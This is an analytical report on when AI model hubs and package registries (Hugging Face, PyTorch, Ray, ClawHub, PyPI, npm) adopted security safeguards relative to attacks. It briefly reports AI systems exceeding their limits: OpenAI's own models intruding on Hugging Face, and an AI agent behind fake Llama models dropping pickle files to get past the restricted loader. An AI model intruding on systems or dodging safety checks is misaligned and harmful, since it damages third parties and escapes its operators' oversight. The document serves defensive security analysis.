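The recorded date of the first hostile use is usually when somebody first looked for it. JFrog reported a hundred malicious models soon after building a scanner for them, and Koi found hundreds of malicious skills by examining all of ClawHub. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, in which case the safeguards came later, relative to the first attack, than the table suggests.

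Counting researchers' tests as attacks can make the harm appear to have started earlier. Most of the models JFrog found seem to have been harmless proofs of concept. If only uploads meant to deceive strangers count, the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 is a stronger candidate for the first hostile pickle. PyTorch's new default would then have come 14 months before the harm, not 11 months after it. The ByteDance attack still came before the default, but the attacker worked with the victims and did not need a public hub.

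Compromises are even easier to miss than uploads. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how slowly OpenAI understood what its own models had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the public disclosure, to ask about the effects of the attack. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in a separate investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI operated the intruding software and still took a week after the last recorded action to recognise the attack, so a small company whose key has been stolen may never find out.

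Prevented harm leaves almost no evidence. Nobody counts the malicious files that PyTorch's loader blocked or the attackers who gave up. An attacker's change of method can be an indirect sign that a safeguard worked. For example, the AI agent behind the fake Llama models left pickle files, which the restricted loader would have blocked, out of its second model. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim. The defences may have worked, Hugging Face may have acted quickly, or nobody else may have loaded the models.

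Unit 42 described a case in which the fix may have come before any harm. Its researchers found AI libraries that ran a model's metadata as code, and popular models using those libraries had tens of millions of downloads. They told the affected companies in April 2025 and waited for them to respond before publishing. By December they had found no malicious model that used the flaws. Cases like this attract less attention than break-ins, so a history based on published incidents probably underrepresents them.

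### What prompted each change

A default that changed after an attack did not necessarily change because of it. NumPy stopped loading pickles automatically in 2019 after a CVE, without any known wave of attacks. Hugging Face and its partners decided to make safetensors their default in 2023 after a successful audit, and the format's speed was also a reason.

PyTorch's change had several causes. The ByteDance attack strengthened mikaylagawarecki's argument for it, but there is no sign that the project started because of the attack. PyTorch announced the new default with version 2.6 as a security improvement that would break compatibility. Projects save such changes for numbered releases, so the release schedule explains the exact date better than any incident does. Similarly, when version 2.11 began asking users before it ran code from unfamiliar repositories, PyTorch explained the risk of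 the old behaviour in its release notes and mentioned no attack.

Hugging Face recommended narrow tokens in its notice about the Spaces break-in, but TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company already considered them the default. Lanyado's discovery of leaked tokens six months earlier is a more likely reason for them than the break-in, although the company did not say so. The break-in did lead directly to the removal of the old organisation-wide tokens.

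Anyscale announced Ray's login feature three days after a report of new attacks, too soon to have written the feature in response. The company had promised a login in 2023, and attacks had been publicly known since March 2024. Ray's default changed 46 days after the US government listed the browser flaw that a token would have stopped. The listing may have hastened the change, but the only evidence is the order of events.

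The link with harm is much clearer for ClawHub's scanners and Hugging Face's decision to block the metadata service across its cluster. Regulation has had little visible effect so far. The European Union's requirement for secure default settings does not apply until December 2027.

### How PyPI and npm compare

PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, had to solve similar problems, so comparing when they added safeguards shows whether delays this long are peculiar to AI. Both now offer trusted publishing, a way to log in without stored tokens. Hugging Face added this kind of login for automated build systems in June 2026.

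| Safeguard | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login available | 2019 | By February 2022 | By 2024 |
| Two-factor login enforced | January 2024, for all users | During 2022, for maintainers of the most important packages | No, but paying organisations can require it of their members |
| Trusted publishing available | April 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Quarantine of suspicious projects | August 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |

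PyPI's work on two-factor login began with a grant in 2019, according to *2FA Required for PyPI* (Fiedler, 2024). In July 2022, PyPI announced that it would require a second factor from the maintainers of the top 1% of projects, and Google's security team paid for 4,000 hardware keys to help them. PyPI extended the requirement to all users on 1 January 2024, more than four years after the work began.

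PyPI (2023) explained why it had extended its two-factor authentication requirement beyond the top 1% of projects. An attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages on a victim's computer, and it may be an obscure one. The administrators had also become more confident in their system, trusted publishing had made two-factor authentication less of a nuisance, and GitHub was preparing its own users for a similar rule. The Python Software Foundation had found money for a security engineer, and the administrators expected fewer urgent requests about stolen accounts. PyPI had seen account thefts before, but it does not seem to have timed the requirement in response to any single attack.

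npm, which GitHub runs, started with its most important packages. GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) covered the 100 packages that the most other packages depended on. By November, GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) had extended the rule to packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. The voluntary approach had not achieved much. In May 2022, TechRepublic's *GitHub starts 2FA transition for all contributors* reported that only 6.44% of npm users had turned on a second factor.

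Harm played a bigger part in npm's next security changes. GitHub launched trusted publishing for npm on 31 July 2025 and at first let maintainers adopt it at their own pace (GitHub, 2025). On 14 September, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' secrets and used their accounts to infect more packages. It removed more than 500 infected packages, and GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) set out much stricter publishing rules. Decipher (2025) reports that the worm sped up work already under way.

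In October 2025, GitHub limited new npm tokens, which could previously last forever, to 90 days and announced the end of npm's oldest type of token (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). Existing tokens kept their expiry dates. In May 2026, npm added an option to hold each new version in a queue until a person approves it with a second factor (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Maintainers can restrict their build system to adding versions to this queue, so an attacker who takes over the build system cannot release anything without that approval. The queue works only for packages that already exist on npm, according to InfoQ (2026).

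PyPI introduced quarantine because its administrators' main response to a malware report had been to delete the project, which was almost impossible to undo. A quarantined project stays on the site, but nobody can install or change it. An administrator can therefore act on a plausible report late at night, from a phone, and correct a mistake in the morning. By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time.

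Hugging Face copied trusted publishing from package registries, and its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) says its version mirrors theirs. It arrived 38 months after PyPI's and 11 months after npm's, and the registries for Ruby, Rust and .NET packages also had it earlier. Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* still described the second factor as optional in September 2025, 20 months after PyPI began requiring it. Only organisations on paid plans can require it of their members, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*.

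PyPI opened in 2003 and took 16 years to offer two-factor login, whereas Hugging Face had it within about five years of becoming the main place to share models. But PyPI's developers had to work out how such protections would suit a registry run largely by volunteers, and Hugging Face could study the result. Once a working design existed, AI platforms were generally no faster than package registries to adopt it, and Hugging Face was slower to adopt trusted publishing than every registry that GitHub named. The main exception is ClawHub, which went from no review to scanning and a strict rule on file types in about four months, although it could have copied both before it opened.

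The registries' experience also shows that an optional safeguard may achieve little. In late 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, an AI library, first through its compromised build system and then with the project's PyPI token (PyPI, 2024). Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker from using the token because it protects a person's login, not a token that a program holds. PyPI had already offered trusted publishing, which makes such tokens unnecessary, for 20 months, although it could not have stopped the releases made through the build system. Trusted publishing had been available for 35 months when an attacker also used a token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026.

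### Why defaults change late

The best-supported reason for delaying safeguards is that they can break things that work. PyTorch delayed its new default for this reason, and some users later undid the change. In one case, recorded in code.fizz.buzz's *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, a library for saving PyTorch models could no longer load its files. The person who packaged it for a large Linux software collection restored unrestricted loading, so everyone who installed that package lost the protection. The end of npm's old tokens in late 2025 similarly disrupted how many maintainers published their packages, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*.

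This explanation does not fit ClawHub, which had no existing skills to break when it opened. It also does not fit Hugging Face's metadata service, because blocking containers from reaching the service would not have stopped any model from loading.

Competition for users may explain more of these cases. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a software company in a young market often does best to release early and secure the product later. Users want the platform that other users and developers have already chosen, so a small lead can grow into control of the market. Strict security also makes work harder for the developers whose products attract users. On this account, releasing an insecure early version is a sensible business decision rather than an oversight.

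Parts of the record fit Anderson's account. ClawHub opened with almost no checks on publishers and grew very quickly. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that Wiz, after its work on Hugging Face, warned that other AI hosts would probably struggle to isolate customers from one another because they run customers' code while growing unusually fast. This evidence shows rapid growth but doesn't establish anyone's reasons for their security decisions. Competition also cannot be the whole explanation, because PyPI wasn't competing commercially and still took more than four years to require two-factor authentication.

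Anderson also wrote about people who could prevent a loss but do not bear it. When intruders mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters, the clusters' owners, not Anyscale, paid for the computing time. In 2024, Hugging Face usually flagged suspicious models without removing them, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that users downloaded them at their own risk. The low use of two-factor login on npm fits the same pattern, because a maintainer has to deal with the extra step at every login while most of the benefit goes to strangers who install the package.

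Some open-source developers object that businesses gain from stricter security while unpaid volunteers do the work. Donald Stufft, who wrote PyPI's 2023 announcement, replied that individual developers are more exposed than companies, because a company can hire people to check its software and may have insurance. That is a good reason to protect individuals, but it does not address the complaint about unpaid work. Free hardware keys and funded staff do more to address it.

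If companies change defaults late because the harm falls on others, a company should act faster when it is the victim. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, announcing its main repairs within days of the last recorded action in the attack, while Ray's users waited years for a login. The comparison is imperfect because a platform can change its own servers without asking anyone to update.

Small platforms can also attract attackers, so early security would not necessarily have been wasted effort. Attackers reached ClawHub within weeks, while the registry was still small. They seem to care less about the number of files than about how many people they can reach, and OpenClaw's users had given their agents access to passwords and accounts. Criminals had also practised using fake names and false installation instructions elsewhere, so they needed little time to adapt. Size may still matter, since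 the known attacks on Hugging Face became more frequent and more clearly criminal as the hub grew, though more researchers were also looking for them.

### The case for waiting

Developers have some good reasons not to enforce every safeguard at once. They cannot know in advance which published weaknesses attackers will use. There is no public record of an attack through a reused Hugging Face name or through the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's loader, whereas a program broken by a new safeguard causes immediate and certain disruption. A rule imposed too early can also drive people away from the protected system. When PyPI announced its first two-factor requirement in 2022, some developers chose to distribute their code elsewhere.

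PyPI used the delay to make its two-factor authentication rule easier to follow before it covered everyone. It began with the most important projects, learned how many people would need help, and built trusted publishing so that most releases would not involve the second factor.

Waiting often makes the later change harder. Every month that pickle remained the normal format added files that a stricter loader might reject. The number of Ray servers exposed to the internet grew enormously while the software had no login, and each of their owners now has to set one up. A secure default set early would have affected fewer people, most of whom would have been building something new.

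Developers can also avoid much of the disruption by applying safeguards to new users first, since they have no old files or habits to protect. PyPI required a second factor from new accounts before existing ones, and Ray first applied its new default to clusters that a script starts on a single machine. PyTorch could not separate its users as easily, because a new user may want to load a model that someone saved years ago.

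None of this justifies delaying a fix that breaks nothing. Hugging Face could have blocked its dataset workers from reaching the metadata service in April 2024, when it dealt with the same weakness in the service that ran models, and its users would not have noticed.
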